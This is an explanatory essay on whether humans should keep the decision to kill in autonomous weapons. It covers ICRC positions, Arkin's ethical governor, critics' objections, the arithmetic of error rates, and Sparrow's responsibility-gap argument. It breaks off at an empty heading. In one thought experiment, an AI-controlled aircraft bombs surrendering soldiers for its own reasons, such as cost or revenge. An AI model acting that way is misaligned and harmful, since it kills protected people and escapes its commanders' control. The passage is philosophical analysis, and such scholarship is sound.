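# Capability-based and legitimacy-based arguments for keeping humans in lethal decisions

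## Two kinds of reason for keeping a human in the decision to kill

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Governments, armed forces, lawyers and philosophers have argued for more than a decade over whether anyone should use such weapons against people. Many objectors want humans to keep making the decision to kill, but for different reasons, which do not all depend on the same facts.

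Suppose a drone's camera shows a soldier in a trench bending over a rifle. He may be about to fire it, or he may be laying it down to surrender, in which case the laws of war forbid attacking him. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva organisation that promotes those laws, warns in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) that the two movements could look much alike to a sensor. The drone's software matches the image to a stored description of an enemy soldier, and the drone fires. One person objects that the drone may have killed a man who was surrendering. Another objects even if the soldier was about to shoot, because a computer program has no standing to decide whether he lives.

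A capability-based argument is a complaint about error, that a machine must not decide because it would decide worse than a human, or not well enough. A legitimacy-based argument is a complaint about standing, that a machine must not decide even if it decides well, because someone must be accountable for the death, because the people affected have not consented, or because such a death violates human dignity. A better camera helps answer the first complaint but not the second.

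### Weapons, loops and the law

A weapon is autonomous if, once a human has switched it on, sensor readings trigger its attacks. The readings may be of heat, shape, speed or a radar signal, and they must fit a general "target profile", such as that of a type of military vehicle. In an earlier report, *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* (2018), the ICRC compared this with ordinary gunnery. A gunner attacks a specific armoured vehicle in a specific place at that moment, whereas the user of an autonomous weapon orders an attack on any armoured vehicle with a certain signature in a given area over the next minutes or hours.

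A weapon can be autonomous without artificial intelligence. The ICRC counts landmines as autonomous weapons, along with the guns that shoot down missiles approaching a ship and some loitering munitions, which circle an area until they find a target. Weapons that only steer themselves or lock on to a target a human has picked do not count, and neither do decision-support systems, which are programs that help people choose what to attack. States negotiating under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) have provisionally accepted a similar description in the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the draft of their Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems. They add that a weapon still counts if a human set the parameters of the target beforehand. In September 2026 the chair of the UN talks was still explaining that a weapon is therefore autonomous if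 a human names only a class of targets and the system picks within it.

Writers usually describe the human's role in terms of a "loop". With a human in the loop, nothing happens until a person approves the particular attack. With a human on the loop, the machine acts by itself and a person can interrupt it. With the human out of the loop, a person launches the weapon and takes no further part. These categories blur quickly. In an example from a handbook entry, *Warfare* (2026), a commander switches on a sentry gun that fires at anything moving within an area, and can also switch it off. *Warfare* classes the gun as out-of-the-loop despite the off switch, because once it is on, it selects and engages targets by itself, but treats the difference between on and out of the loop as one of degree. Where a weapon fires faster than a person can react, the ICRC observed, a supervisor may be able to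 stop it only after a bad attack, in time to prevent the next one. A supervisor's presence therefore does not exclude a weapon from the definition of an autonomous weapon. By the ICRC's account, a human operator supervises almost all existing autonomous weapons in real time.

Anyone who attacks, with any weapon, must obey three rules of the laws of war. The rule of distinction allows a force to aim its attacks at combatants and military objects, but never at civilians. The rule of proportionality forbids attacks whose expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. The rule of precautions in attack requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to check the target, limit civilian harm, and call off the attack if it turns out to break either of the other rules.

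The objectors want what is usually called meaningful human control, which is human involvement substantial enough that a person, not the machine, counts as having decided to use force. Article 36, a British campaign group, first proposed it as a standard for each individual attack. How much control is enough remains unsettled. In 2018 the ICRC asked for a sufficiently direct and close connection between what the user intends and what the weapon does in a specific attack. The human rights lawyer Christof Heyns, in his 2017 article *Autonomous weapons in armed conflict and the right to a dignified life*, thought that a human who only programs the weapon might have enough control, provided that someone can also override it and that events move slowly enough to make overriding it possible in practice. The phrase still appears in the title of the ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2026), a statement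 from November that year. States in the CCW talks prefer "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

None of these formulas includes a reason for requiring a human. One government may want human control because a person catches mistakes, and another because it thinks people should make the decision to kill, but both can endorse the same formula. The ICRC remarked in 2018 that states had not always made clear which reason, or which mixture, they had in mind.

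### "Can they do it?" and "should they do it?"

Heyns separated the reasons with two questions. By "can they do it?" he meant whether machines comply with the laws of war at least as well as humans when choosing targets. He did not demand perfection, since he thought human compliance with those laws "appallingly low". He imagined a variant of the Turing test in which experts examine the results of attacks and try to identify which ones a machine directed. The answer to his question would be yes once machines consistently matched or beat humans.

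Heyns used "should they do it?" to ask whether an algorithm may hold the power of life and death over a person at all, even when the machine hits a lawful target. An objection based only on "can they do it?" is, in Heyns's terms, pragmatic, and technical progress may overcome it. His own objection was also principled, and rested largely on human dignity.

The ICRC made a similar distinction in its 2018 report, which followed a two-day meeting with independent experts. It separated objections "based on the limits of technology" from those "independent of technological capability", and judged the second kind more interesting for policy because it is hard to predict how technology will develop. The second kind included the loss of human dignity and the loss of human agency in decisions to use force, which leads to a responsibility gap (a wrongful death for which nobody fairly bears responsibility).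 It also included the growing distance between people and the battlefield, which may make violence easier. This last objection is a forecast about how people will behave once they have such weapons, and making the weapons more accurate would do little to reduce this concern.

Heyns and the ICRC divide the arguments in nearly the same way, but they classify accountability differently. Heyns discussed accountability for errors under "can they do it?", while the ICRC put responsibility among the objections that hold whatever the technology. Heyns was concerned with cases in which a machine hits the wrong target and the law needs someone to prosecute, which would become rarer as machines made fewer errors and disappear if they made none. The ICRC was concerned with every killing, including lawful ones. On its argument, a morally responsible person must be able to give a reason for killing a particular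 person in particular circumstances, and a match with a stored signature explains only what caused the attack. Heyns also allowed for moral and political responsibility for lawful killings, but under "should they do it?" An appeal to accountability can therefore be either kind of argument.

### The perfect-machine question

We can test any argument that a human must decide by asking whether it would still hold if the machine made no targeting errors. We call this the perfect-machine question. The imagined machine never strikes a person whom the law protects and never causes excessive civilian harm. The test doesn't depend on anyone expecting to build one, and the ICRC points out that nothing is wholly predictable and reliable, including weapons under direct human control. We assume a perfect machine only to set accuracy aside and see what remains in dispute.

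Suppose enemy soldiers are driving ordinary utility trucks, and a commander wants to send an autonomous weapon after them. The ICRC objects that civilians may be fleeing in trucks of the same shape, which could trigger the weapon. This argument is capability-based because it would no longer apply if the weapon never confused the two. Anyone who raised it would then have to accept the weapon or find another reason to refuse it.

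Heyns's example from the courts is an easy case of a legitimacy-based argument. Even if lawyers could not tell a computer's rulings apart from those of human judges, Heyns would not have let it pass sentence, because he regarded justice as a strictly human affair. His argument is legitimacy-based because he had already granted the computer's accuracy, so more evidence of it would not have changed his mind. One can disagree with him, since a defendant might well prefer a consistent machine to a tired judge.

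The question separates the two kinds of argument but does not measure their strength. An objection may fall away and still be an excellent reason not to use the weapons that exist now, and few people may share the intuition behind an objection that survives.

### Arguments that belong on both sides

Other arguments are hard to classify, often because the same sentence can express two of them. "Machines cannot weigh proportionality" is an example. It may mean that machines do the weighing badly. Heyns gave reasons to think so. Lawyers interpret the rule by appeal to "common sense", "good faith" and the standard of a reasonable commander, and a target's military value changes from moment to moment during a conflict. A single algorithm written in advance is unlikely to contain every answer. He called it an open question whether technology would ever do this reliably, so later advances could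 answer the objection.

But the sentence may also mean that a machine should not weigh civilian lives against military gain, even if the results are good. This reading has a basis in law. States have provisionally agreed in the GGE on LAWS that the laws of war impose obligations on states, parties to a conflict and individuals, "not on machines". The ICRC concludes that humans must themselves determine whether an attack is lawful and must answer for that determination. It even objects to saying that the weapon makes a "decision", since in its view a human always makes the decision to launch. The user must therefore judge every strike the weapon might carry out before switching it on.

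Both readings appear in the ICRC's 2025 paper. Besides the point about whom the law binds, it includes the claim that only humans can "reliably" assess the context of a gesture of surrender, and that such assessments cannot be turned into formulae for a target profile. The claim about reliability concerns performance. The claim about formulae concerns engineering, and it has less force against a system that learns from examples than against one whose makers write out its rules. One can find out which reading a person holds by asking whether they would still require a human to decide if a machine's proportionality judgements always matched those of the best commanders. If they would not, their argument is capability-based.

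The unpredictability of systems that learn is both a technical problem and a problem of responsibility. A learning system may pick up something its developers did not intend, and people can often see its inputs and outputs but not what happens between them. If the system keeps learning after it is tested, the tests no longer show how it will behave. These are reasons to expect it to attack the wrong targets. The ICRC also treats predictability as the link between a user's intention and the outcome. A commander who cannot foresee what a weapon will do has hardly chosen the outcome and is difficult to blame for it.

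Error-free targeting would solve only part of this, because a person who launches a weapon that hits only lawful targets may still not know which ones it will hit, where or when. The ICRC holds that this uncertainty weakens moral responsibility even when the attack is lawful. A sceptic could reply that an officer who sends out a patrol does not know whom the patrol will shoot either. The ICRC could answer that a human on the patrol still chooses each target and can give a reason afterwards. Whether that answer is good enough depends on whether responsibility for a death requires that someone chose the victim, or only that someone knowingly accepted the terms on which the weapon would select its targets.

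Some arguments that look like arguments of principle contain a hidden capability premise, an assumption about what machines cannot do. The ICRC's 2018 report, for example, argues that even if a weapon can recognise enemy combatants, it will attack whenever the signature matches, while a human who sees the same soldier may hold fire for wider ethical reasons although the attack would be lawful. This argument appeals to human agency, but it also assumes that a machine could not hold fire in those cases. If engineers built one that spared everyone a humane soldier would have spared, that would satisfy an objector who cared about the lives, but not one who thinks that mercy counts only when a person chooses it.

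The perfect-machine question, taken literally, does not cover this premise, because shooting a lawful target is not a targeting error. It helps to find each "cannot" in an argument and ask what would follow if the machine could.

Greater accuracy has no bearing on some of these assumptions about machines. Heyns wrote that jailing or fining a robot would be futile, and that machines by their nature do not understand what it is to take a life. *Warfare* sketches a machine that would put those assumptions in doubt because it had something like moral agency, and people might ask why anyone else should answer for what it did. No such machine exists, and more accurate targeting would not by itself turn a drone into one.

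## Ronald Arkin's proposal for robots that obey the laws of war better than soldiers

Heyns thought soldiers obeyed the laws of war badly, but he still did not want machines to take over. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, had an equally low opinion of soldiers but drew the opposite conclusion. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, he argued that robots, without being perfectly ethical, could eventually obey those laws better than soldiers do, and that fewer civilians would die as a result.

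Arkin's argument is purely capability-based, but it favours robots over soldiers. It does not depend on who has standing to kill, and it would fail if the robots turned out to kill more civilians than soldiers did.

Arkin gave six reasons to expect robots to do better than soldiers. A robot need not protect itself, so it can hold fire when identification is uncertain, whereas a frightened soldier may shoot first. Its sensors, such as radar that sees through walls, may come to surpass human eyes and ears. It has no fear or anger to distort its decisions. It can avoid "scenario fulfilment", the tendency of people under stress to fit new information to what they already believe. This tendency may have contributed to the warship USS Vincennes shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. A robot can also combine information from many sources faster than a person can. Finally, a robot serving alongside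 soldiers could record their violations, which might discourage soldiers from committing them.

Engineers can leave fear out of a robot today, but Arkin knew that better sensors and better use of them were forecasts. He listed software that distinguishes combatants from non-combatants among the "daunting problems" still to solve.

### How the ethical governor works

The US Army Research Office paid for the work. Arkin's final report to the office, *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment* (2009), described the aim as an artificial "conscience" for a robot. The central component is a program he called the ethical governor, after the device that keeps a steam engine within safe limits. The rest of the robot's software proposes an action, such as firing a missile at a convoy, and the governor checks the proposal before it reaches the weapons.

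Arkin's team stored each rule as a record containing a plain-language description, the rule's origin, a mark showing whether it applies on the current mission, and a logical formula. The formula for protecting cultural property, for example, blocks the shot if the software has identified the target and the target is near a cultural landmark. Rules from the laws of war are in a long-term memory that no one person can change. A short-term memory holds the rules of engagement, the orders that set when and where a force may fire on a particular mission.

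Some rules are prohibitions and others are obligations, such as "enemy convoys must be engaged". The robot may fire only if no prohibition applies and at least one obligation does. It is not enough that the law permits a shot; somebody must also have ordered shots at that kind of target. Each time the robot's software proposes to fire, the governor runs through these steps:

1. The vision software labels the possible target, for instance as a combatant, and attaches a number for its certainty. If the number is below a threshold that people set before the mission, the robot holds fire and may move to get a better view.
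2. The governor turns sensor readings, map data and mission orders into true-or-false statements, such as "the target is inside the kill zone".
3. It compares these with the prohibitions. A single match blocks the shot.
4. It compares them with the obligations. If none matches, the robot carries on with its mission without firing.
5. It searches the available weapons and release positions for the combination that would destroy the target with the least harm to people and buildings. If even the best option would do too much harm for a target of that importance, it blocks the shot.

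In symbols, the robot may fire only when D ∧ ¬(F₁ ∨ … ∨ Fₘ) ∧ (O₁ ∨ … ∨ Oₙ) ∧ P is true. D means that the identification is certain enough, each F means that a prohibition applies, each O means that an obligation applies, and P means that the expected harm is acceptable.

P depends on a table that people fill in beforehand. In the prototype, which used hypothetical values, the table allowed no collateral damage for a target of the lowest importance, low damage for the next grade, and high damage for the highest grade. The governor only estimates the harm and checks it against the table, so the people who fill in the table are the ones who weigh civilian lives against military gain.

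The team tested the governor on a simulated drone. One scenario was modelled on a 2006 incident in which American forces declined to bomb Taliban fighters at a funeral. The drone found enemy troops in a cemetery, and the governor blocked the attack. In another scenario, the drone found a convoy between a hospital, an apartment building and a parked taxi. The search produced a position for dropping a bomb that would spare both buildings but might kill anyone in the taxi, and the governor allowed the attack. Even when it works as intended, the governor will sometimes allow attacks that kill civilians, because the rule of proportionality allows some such attacks.

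These simulations supplied the drone with correct identifications. They show that a program can apply rules to facts it already has, which few people doubted, but they don't test whether a robot could gather such facts in a real war.

A human can override the governor in either direction, but forcing an attack is harder than stopping one. In the design described in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* (Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, 2009), one operator can stop an attack immediately from the console, without explanation. Forcing an attack that the governor has blocked requires coded authorisation from two people, ideally the operator and an immediate superior. The screen lists each rule that the attack would break, the operator ticks them off one by one, and the system notifies higher authorities. Arkin and colleagues allowed that an imminent catastrophe might justify forcing an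 attack, but they generally recommended against this override and thought it might be wise to leave it out, so that the system could "only err on the side of not firing".

That claim is too strong. Leaving out the override stops people from ordering an unlawful shot, but if the vision software labels a farmer as a combatant with high certainty, the robot can still kill the farmer even if every later step works correctly.

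### The soldiers he compared them with

Arkin's main evidence of how soldiers behave was a survey by a US Army mental health team in Iraq in late summer and early autumn 2006. The team collected anonymous answers from 1,320 soldiers and 447 Marines and held focus groups. According to the Army's news release, *Mental Health Advisory Team IV Findings Released* (Harben, 2007), commanders in Iraq had asked the team to examine ethical conduct for the first time so that they could improve training.

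About 10 per cent of the soldiers and Marines surveyed admitted that they had hit or kicked a non-combatant, or damaged Iraqi property, when it was not necessary. Only 47 per cent of soldiers and 38 per cent of Marines agreed that non-combatants should be treated with dignity and respect, and 17 per cent overall thought that all non-combatants should be treated as insurgents. Well over a third would have allowed torture to save a comrade or get important information. By Arkin's account, 45 per cent of soldiers and 60 per cent of Marines did not agree that they would report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent non-combatant. Those who reported high levels of anger or heavy combat were nearly twice as likely to have mistreated someone.

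*Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment* (Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues, 2011) puts the share of soldiers willing to report such a killing at 44 per cent, whereas Arkin's number implies 55. A senior Army medical official, quoted in the U.S. Army's *Defense Department Releases Mental Health Assessment Findings*, replied that the troops who had such thoughts had not acted on them. That may be true of those who only approved of torture, but it is hard to reconcile with the tenth who reported mistreating people or property themselves.

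The larger problem is that the survey recorded soldiers' own accounts of their attitudes and of mostly lesser misconduct. It did not measure how often soldiers mistake civilians for combatants or how many civilians they wrongly kill. A robot that never mistreated anyone would do better than these soldiers on the questions about mistreatment, but if it could not tell a shovel from a rifle, it might still kill far more civilians.

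Soldiers could also improve. Warner and colleagues studied a brigade in Iraq whose officers used clips from war films to lead 60- to 90-minute discussions of ethical problems. They compared 397 soldiers surveyed before the training with 421 surveyed about three months after it. The share reporting needless damage to property fell from 13.6 to 5.0 per cent, and the share willing to report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent person rose from 42 to 64 per cent. The share admitting to hitting or kicking fell from 6.1 to 3.3 per cent, but that drop could be due to chance. The study had no randomly chosen control group, so something other than the training may have changed the answers. Still, a robot that behaves better than the soldiers of 2006 may not behave better than soldiers trained in this way.

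### What the critics thought machines could not do

Noel Sharkey, a roboticist at the University of Sheffield, disputed the governor's underlying assumption that a robot can tell combatants from civilians. He argued that a robot's sensors might detect a human being but could not establish that the person was a combatant. He also argued that a programmer could not simply write the distinction into code, because the law defines a civilian mainly as someone who is not a combatant and leaves the rest to common sense, which robots lacked.

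On proportionality, Sharkey distinguished the easy problem of choosing the weapon and aim that will do the least harm from the hard problem of deciding whether the military gain justifies the remaining harm. The search in Arkin's governor is meant to address the easy problem, but the governor has only its table for the hard one.

In *Losing Humanity* (2012), the campaign group Human Rights Watch imagined a frightened mother running towards a soldier and shouting at her two children to stop playing with toy guns. A soldier might understand her fear and the children's game, while a robot might detect only a person running towards it and two armed people. In response to Arkin's point about emotion, Human Rights Watch argued that a robot without anger also lacks compassion, which sometimes stops soldiers from killing.

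Human Rights Watch argued in *Making the Case* (2016) that to recognise a person who is surrendering or harmless, a machine would have to judge intentions from tone of voice, facial expression and body language. Like Heyns, it doubted that a programmer could foresee every judgement of proportionality, and it added that the judgement must hold at the moment of the strike. A commander who weighed proportionality only at launch would be relying on the manufacturer's predictions of how the weapon would behave.

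Nearly all of these arguments are capability-based, and some have held up better than others. Human Rights Watch reasoned partly from the premise that people must program machines in advance. That premise, like Sharkey's point about definitions, is much weaker now that image recognition learns from examples. His point about common sense has weakened less, because a system can learn from a million pictures of people with rifles and still misread a mother chasing her children if none of the pictures showed a similar scene. The claim that machines would be "highly unlikely" ever to have the necessary human traits was a prediction about technology, and an opponent could answer it with another prediction.

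Human Rights Watch also objected to the proposal to use the weapons only where they are safe, such as against an isolated target in a desert. It pointed out that makers and users of cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs over an area, had offered the same defence, but armies then used them in populated areas of Iraq in 2003 and Lebanon in 2006. This objection is more about the weapon's owners than the weapon itself, so it would hold unless the machine were safe everywhere they might be tempted to send it.

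Horowitz (2016), in *The Ethics & Morality of Robotic Warfare*, observed that many of these arguments can support either side. A soldier may spare a man who seems about to surrender, but may also kill out of revenge or exhaustion. Which happens more often is an empirical question, and in 2016 there was little evidence because the weapons hardly existed.

### From a permission to a duty

The American law professors Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman asked what would follow if Arkin turned out to be right and autonomous weapons came to strike the wrong people less often than soldiers do. A ban would then force armies to keep using the less accurate method, and some civilians would die who could have lived. On this view, supporters of a ban have to justify those deaths.

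The argument might support a duty to use such robots, not just permission to use them. The rule of precautions requires commanders to do everything feasible to spare civilians. If a commander had both a soldier and a more accurate machine available for the same attack and sent the soldier, it would be hard to say that the commander had met that requirement.

Human Rights Watch quotes one version of the argument, which warns against giving up "real-world gains consisting of reduced battlefield harm" merely to ensure that some human is always accountable. The organization responds that accountability is a legal obligation that also deters future crimes and gives victims redress.

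Critics who object to the weapons only because of their errors must deny that the machines are more accurate to answer Anderson and Waxman. Those with a legitimacy-based objection can concede the greater accuracy and still oppose the weapons, but they then have to say how many additional civilian deaths they would accept to uphold the principle, which few writers on that side have wanted to do.

Everything here depends on the words "more accurate", and they are less clear than they look.

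### More reliable than whom?

A robot could be compared with the average soldier, the best soldiers, or a soldier aided by the robot's sensors and software. The average soldier is the lowest of these standards. In a survey Arkin conducted for the Army, 66 per cent of respondents wanted higher ethical standards for robots than for soldiers, although policymakers and people with military experience were more likely to want the same standards for both. The typical respondent was a young American or Western European man who liked technology, so the figure can't be generalized to the wider public.

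*We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) gives a good reason to judge robots against soldiers who have machine help. Ramos, a former US Army Ranger, describes a battle in the Afghan mountains in August 2009. His platoon had been fighting for twenty hours when intercepted radio messages indicated that the enemy was closing in. His snipers reported movement through their scopes, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire. They hit the wrong place and wounded two fellow Rangers, one of whom nearly lost his sight. Ramos immediately told his commander that he had made the decision and was responsible for it.

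Ramos nevertheless argues against letting a machine decide in close combat on the ground. A child crouching by a road may be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb, and soldiers work out which from context and behaviour. He writes that software only compares patterns of pixels with patterns it has learned. He would accept autonomous weapons at high altitude or on the open ocean, where there is less to confuse them.

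His own case is awkward for this conclusion, because an experienced leader with observers he trusted made the kind of mistake that people worry machines will make. It looks like the scenario fulfilment that Arkin hoped to avoid. But Arkin's robot might not have held fire, since its governor might have calculated a high certainty from the same three reports. A robot can also risk waiting only when nothing but its own survival is at stake. Arkin and colleagues allowed for robots that fire to defend soldiers under attack, and a delay could be fatal for those soldiers.

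According to Ramos, software that combined the sensor feeds and pointed out contradictions might have helped, with a human still making the decision. If that is right, an autonomous weapon has to do better than the tired platoon leader of 2009 would have done with that software.

### Where, and in whose hands?

Reliability also depends on where people use the weapon. Suppose a hypothetical recogniser detects 95 per cent of combatants and mistakes 1 per cent of civilians for combatants. At a front line with 200 combatants and 10 civilians, it would on average pick out 190 combatants and 0.1 civilians. In a town with 20 combatants and 2,000 civilians, it would pick out 19 combatants and 20 civilians, so more than half of its targets would be civilians even though its error rates are the same. A stricter threshold would spare some of those civilians but miss more combatants.

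The example's assumption that error rates stay constant is generous, because dust, snow, smoke and an enemy who has learned what the software looks for can all raise them. Horowitz noted that a program's consistency, its great advantage over people, could make it fragile in surroundings nobody had prepared it for. He expected the danger to be smaller for a missile launched at a known kind of target than for a drone patrolling in search of insurgents, because the drone has more to distinguish.

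The philosopher Nathan Wood argues more generally, in *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons*, that it makes little sense to ask whether a weapon is reliable without specifying the task and the user. A rifle, for example, jams more often in a sandy desert than in a temperate forest, and less often if a trained marine keeps the sand out of it. An autonomous weapon's reliability depends on still more people, including those who maintain it, repair its software and counter enemy electronic jamming.

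Wood's best example is the anti-radiation missile, which homes in on the strongest source of radio waves in its search area and generally cannot tell a military radar from a civilian transmitter. If a crew fires it where both are present and it destroys the civilian one, anyone who understood the missile would have predicted that result. Wood holds the crew at fault.

This is a good answer to anyone who would condemn or approve all autonomous weapons on the basis of a single error rate. It is a weaker answer to the objection from cluster munitions. If reliability depends on both the weapon and its users, a careless army makes the weapon unreliable, and a manufacturer's test with a careful crew does little to protect civilians.

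### One fault in a thousand drones

An average error rate can also hide how errors cluster. Imagine 1,000 drones, each with an independent 1 per cent chance of striking a wrong target on a given day. They will make about ten wrong strikes a day, and hardly ever more than twenty-five. Now suppose instead that the drones make no errors except on one day in a hundred, when some unusual condition, perhaps a new kind of civilian vehicle, triggers a fault they all share and every drone strikes a wrong target. The average is still ten wrong strikes a day, but all thousand happen on the same day.

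Drones running identical software can all make the same mistake in the same minute. People's errors cluster too, as the agreement among Ramos's snipers and gunners shows, but soldiers in different valleys do not usually err at the same moment. Horowitz also raised the possibility that the algorithms of several countries might react to one another, as trading programs did in the stock market "flash crash" of 2010. But engineers who find a fault can correct it in every drone at once, whereas an army has to retrain its soldiers group by group.

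### Fewer errors per strike, more deaths in total

Suppose, finally, that the machine really is better than the soldier with machine help, in the right places and with competent crews. It may still kill more civilians, because the number of wrongful deaths depends on how often people use it:

expected wrongful deaths = number of strikes × wrongful deaths per strike

In a hypothetical month, soldiers carry out 100 strikes and wrongly kill 0.10 people per strike, or ten people in total. A machine with half that error rate would wrongly kill five people in 100 strikes, but fifteen if commanders used it for 300. At 200 strikes, it would wrongly kill ten, the same number as the soldiers. In general, a machine with a lower error rate reduces total wrongful deaths only if the number of strikes grows by a smaller factor than the error rate falls.

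Armed forces would have reasons to strike more often with such robots. Arkin himself listed lower cost, longer endurance and faster engagement of targets among their attractions, and they put fewer of an army's own soldiers at risk. But more strikes do not always mean more harm. If the additional 200 strikes replaced artillery fire that would have killed 20 civilians, 30 civilians would die without the machine and 15 with it.

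The equation matters for Anderson and Waxman's argument because different people control different parts of it. For a commander who is going to order a particular attack anyway, the more accurate weapon is the better choice, so error rates alone may be enough to create a duty to use the machine. A government deciding whether to buy ten thousand of these weapons, or whether to join a ban, is also deciding how many strikes there will be, so it would also need to forecast how many strikes the war would involve.

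## Robert Sparrow's question of who answers for a robot's war crime

An autonomous weapon that wrongly kills fewer people than soldiers do will still wrongly kill some. When Ramos's platoon wounded two fellow Rangers in Afghanistan, he told his commander that the decision had been his. If an autonomous weapon had fired the shots, it is not obvious who could have claimed the decision as their own.

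In *Killer Robots* (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow argued that in some cases nobody could answer for a robot's war crime, and that using a weapon with this effect is unethical. He had in mind machines that would learn from experience, form something like beliefs and desires, and act on them in ways their makers could not predict. He saw nothing new in missiles that only steer themselves or pursue a target to a limited extent, so his argument covers only some of the weapons that count as autonomous.

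In his example, a column of enemy soldiers has laid down its weapons and clearly wants to surrender. An aircraft controlled by an advanced artificial intelligence bombs them anyway. The machine has not mistaken them for fighters. It has full knowledge of the situation and a reason for killing them, perhaps that guarding prisoners would cost too much, or even revenge for other robots the enemy has destroyed. A human pilot who did this would face trial for a war crime. Sparrow asked whom we should try instead. His argument runs as follows:

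1. A just war requires that someone can justly bear responsibility for the deaths in it, above all those of civilians.
2. When an autonomous weapon does what would be a war crime if a human did it, the candidates are its programmers, the officer who ordered its use and the machine itself.
3. The programmers are not responsible, because they could neither predict nor control what it did.
4. The officer is not responsible, because the machine chose its own target.
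5. The machine is not responsible, because nobody can punish it.
6. It is therefore unethical to use such weapons in war.

Sparrow gave several reasons for requiring a responsible person. If nobody accepts responsibility for killing our enemies, we treat them "like vermin". Their relatives are entitled to know who is responsible and what the reasons were. The laws of war also depend on people obeying them, and armies would behave much worse if courts could never find a culprit. His requirement rules out weapons whose nature makes it typically impossible to hold anyone responsible for the deaths they cause, but it does not demand a culprit for every accident.

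Programmers may be at fault if they were careless. But if they warned the army that the weapon might attack the wrong targets, responsibility passes to whoever used it anyway. And once a weapon has learned enough from its surroundings, blaming its programmers is like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

Armed forces prefer to hold the officer who ordered the attack responsible, as they do when a shell lands off target. Sparrow accepted this for a weapon that is merely unpredictable. But if a machine really chooses its targets, the officer's orders influence its actions without determining them, and Sparrow thought it unfair to punish the officer for the machine's choice.

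An army could try to punish the machine itself by docking its wages, locking it up or giving it electric shocks. Sparrow held that none of this would be punishment unless the machine suffered in a way that moved us as human suffering does. A machine that could suffer like that would be a moral person. Its destruction would matter as much as a soldier's death, so sending it to war in a soldier's place would no longer spare anyone.

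Sparrow compared these machines with child soldiers, who make choices their commanders do not control but understand too little to be responsible for them. An army could still punish the officer, but this would be unjust. Using the weapon is thus unfair either to the people it may kill or to the officer held responsible for what it does.

### Did the machine decide anything?

Robillard (2017), in *No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, called this picture of the machine incoherent, because a weapon that makes genuine decisions is responsible for them. He concluded that the real choices belong to the people who design and deploy the weapon. He wrote in the Oxford Uehiro Centre's *What the present debate about autonomous weapons is getting wrong* (2017) that there are "no killer robots, just us".

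Child soldiers are a problem for this argument. A ten-year-old with a rifle does decide to shoot, but few people would hold the child fully responsible. Robillard's conclusion still fits existing weapons well. The international lawyer Kevin Jon Heller makes a similar point in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*. He argues that the weapon carries out targeting rules that people gave it, even when nobody foresaw the result, so humans have decided what kinds of people and objects it will attack. This establishes who chose the rules, but not whom to blame when they have a result that nobody could have foreseen.

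Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, accepted that responsibility gaps can exist but denied that child soldiers create one. Their example of a possible gap is the murder of a toddler, James Bulger, by two ten-year-old boys in Britain in 1993. If the boys' parents could not reasonably have foreseen it, nobody was fully responsible. But when child soldiers in the Lord's Resistance Army, a Ugandan rebel group, kill people, its leader Joseph Kony and his adult lieutenants are responsible because they armed the children and led them out to fight. By the same reasoning, anyone who gives a weapon to a machine that is unfit to use it is negligent and must answer for what the machine does.

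This uses Sparrow's own comparison against him, but it works only where arming the machine was itself wrong. Kony knew that unjust killings would follow, but an officer who sends out a well-tested weapon with a good record may have done nothing wrong, even if the weapon then bombs prisoners.

### What the officer controls

The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich used a definition of control to defend the view that the commander is responsible. On his definition, a commander controls an outcome if it would happen in all relevantly similar situations where the commander gives a certain order, and in none where the commander does not. Suppose a commander orders a drone to patrol a region and attack legitimate targets. The commander does not control whether it bombs one particular column, because in a slightly different situation the same order might have led it to bomb something else, or nothing.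 But without the order it would have bombed nobody, so the commander does control whether people in the region are at risk of being bombed.

Himmelreich compared the commander with a killer who starts a machine that picks at random which of two captives dies. The killer does not control the choice, but nobody would excuse him for that reason. The comparison might seem unfair to a commander with good intentions, so Himmelreich added the example of a mountain rescue leader who orders a dangerous rescue in which the climber and a ranger die. The leader has to explain the decision even if it was reasonable.

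Sparrow had already conceded something close to this for artillery. The remaining dispute is whether being responsible for putting the prisoners at risk amounts to being responsible for killing them. Himmelreich thought it did not, and held the commander responsible only for the risk. An inquiry could then question the commander, but a court could not convict anyone if the commander had taken every reasonable care.

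### Deaths that are nobody's fault

Simpson and Müller argued that societies already accept some deaths for which nobody is to blame. Engineers build a bridge to a required standard, for instance to carry vehicles of up to five tons. If the bridge collapses under a seven-ton truck, the driver is at fault. If it collapses because the builders put too much sand in the concrete, they are at fault, and probably the inspector is too. But if it collapses in a once-in-300-years flood, there may be no one to blame, because the money needed to make it strong enough could do more good elsewhere. Likewise, a drug company may owe compensation to a patient who suffers a rare side effect, even though selling the drug was not wrong.

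Simpson and Müller applied the same reasoning to weapons. Suppose the required standard allows a robot to attack one civilian for every hundred combatants. If the regulators, engineers and officers have all done their jobs, nobody is to blame for that civilian's death. Simpson and Müller would allow this if the robot exposes the other side's civilians to less risk than an all-human force would, and if that risk is as low as the technology permits.

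People who cross a bridge choose to do so and benefit from it, whereas civilians in a war zone have not agreed to face robots. Simpson and Müller answered that these civilians do benefit if the alternative is a more dangerous war between human soldiers. They also considered whether the robots' owners would be sacrificing civilians to protect their own troops. If 20 million people each face a 1 in 500,000 risk of death, 40 of them can be expected to die. One policy cuts the expected deaths to 11 but makes a million people five times more likely to die. A second policy removes the risk for half the population and halves it for everyone else, which cuts the expected deaths to 10 and makes nobody worse off. Simpson and Müller thought that good enough robots would resemble the second policy, with soldiers safe at home and civilians safer than before.

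The comparison assumes that the war would have happened anyway. If robots lead a government into a war it would otherwise have avoided, they increase the risk to civilians. Simpson and Müller acknowledged that the weapons might make war too likely and did not claim to have answered that objection.

Sparrow too allowed for blameless accidents. His disagreement with Simpson and Müller is over whether an army may choose a weapon that it knows will keep causing deaths for which nobody is to blame.

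### What a court could do

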